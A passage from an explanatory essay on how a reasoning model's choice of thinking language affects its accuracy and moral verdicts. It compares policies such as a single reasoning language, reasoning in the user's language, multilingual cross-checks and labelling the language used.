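Finally, better judgment may matter more than reasoning the user can read. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes per 100 legal questions when it reasons in English and 15 when it reasons in Korean, and a Korean user can catch mistakes only in the Korean traces. Reasoning in Korean leaves the user with fewer mistakes only if they catch more than 5 of the 15. In general, if the error rate is e₁ in the more accurate language and e₂ in the readable one, the user has to catch a share of the mistakes greater than 1 − e₁/e₂.

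That share may be small for the newest models. On a multilingual exam, Claude Fable 5.2 scored between 98.5% and 99.8% of its English result in 14 other languages, according to Anthropic's guide. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.0% of its English result in Yoruba. These figures measure the effect of the question's language. The guide does not report which language the models reasoned in, so we can't tell how much accuracy a user would lose by requiring the model to reason in Yoruba. Nobody can calculate the share for moral dilemmas, because the mistakes can't be counted.

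### What each policy gives up

A company could make its model reason in one language for everyone. English is the obvious candidate, and Anthropic used to advise developers that Claude's extended thinking worked best in English. This would remove differences caused by the reasoning language, but not those caused by the input language, which flipped about as many verdicts on the Reddit posts. Most of the world would also be unable to read the reasoning, and the model would lose any advantage in recalling local customs that comes from reasoning in the local language. Saji and colleagues conclude that translating questions into English is not enough for robust multilingual reasoning. The choice of language would also affect the verdicts. If the company chose Chinese, most of the models in the English–Chinese experiment would condemn fewer people everywhere.

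A further practical problem is that small models may not answer in the language they are asked to use. Shafique and Marchisio let two models reason in any language but required answers in the user's language. One of them, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, failed to answer consistently in the requested language for seven of the eight languages.

Reasoning in the user's language lets the user read a visible trace and avoids some translation errors. But it treats users unequally, since the mother and daughter in Vancouver would get verdicts reasoned in different languages. It also lowers accuracy in languages the model knows poorly, and the model may not reason in the language it is told to use. Qi and colleagues report that even the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, reasoned in English when told to use French. Training can make models follow such instructions more often, but Lee and colleagues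 found that training only on Chinese or only on English lowered the model's score on moral questions in that language. They suspect that training in a single language can reinforce its cultural biases.

A model could also reason in several languages and report any disagreement. Some evidence suggests that the languages complement each other. Ye and colleagues compared a small Qwen model's English reasoning with its reasoning in other languages on a set of school mathematics problems. On roughly 3% to 9% of the problems, depending on the language, the model was right in the other language and wrong in English. Disagreement on a moral question would show that the verdict is fragile, and on a legal question it would be a reason to consult a lawyer.

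Going by the flip rates, a service that judged each Reddit post once in English and once in Chinese would report a disagreement on about 18% of them. Perhaps a third of those disagreements would also appear between two identical runs in one language. To separate the effect of language from this random variation, the service would need at least two runs per language, roughly four times the computation of a single run. Users would also lose the simplicity of a single answer. Even when the English and Chinese verdicts agreed, the model might reach a different one in Hindi, and the shared verdict could still be wrong.

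The easiest option is to disclose the reasoning language. A developer could attach a label such as "reasoned mostly in English" without revealing the trace. OpenAI has promised to indicate, in each response from its consumer products, when it has removed information to comply with the law and when it has added information. A language label would extend that practice slightly. Researchers who compare prompts in different languages would also know which language the model mainly reasoned in.

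Labeling a verdict with the language used for reasoning doesn't change the verdict, and most users would not know what to do with the label unless it came with a warning that another language might have given a different answer. Some users might learn to exploit it by asking for reasoning in whichever language is most lenient when they want to be excused. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries could exploit differences between languages, but they released their data and code because they thought responsible disclosure would do more good.
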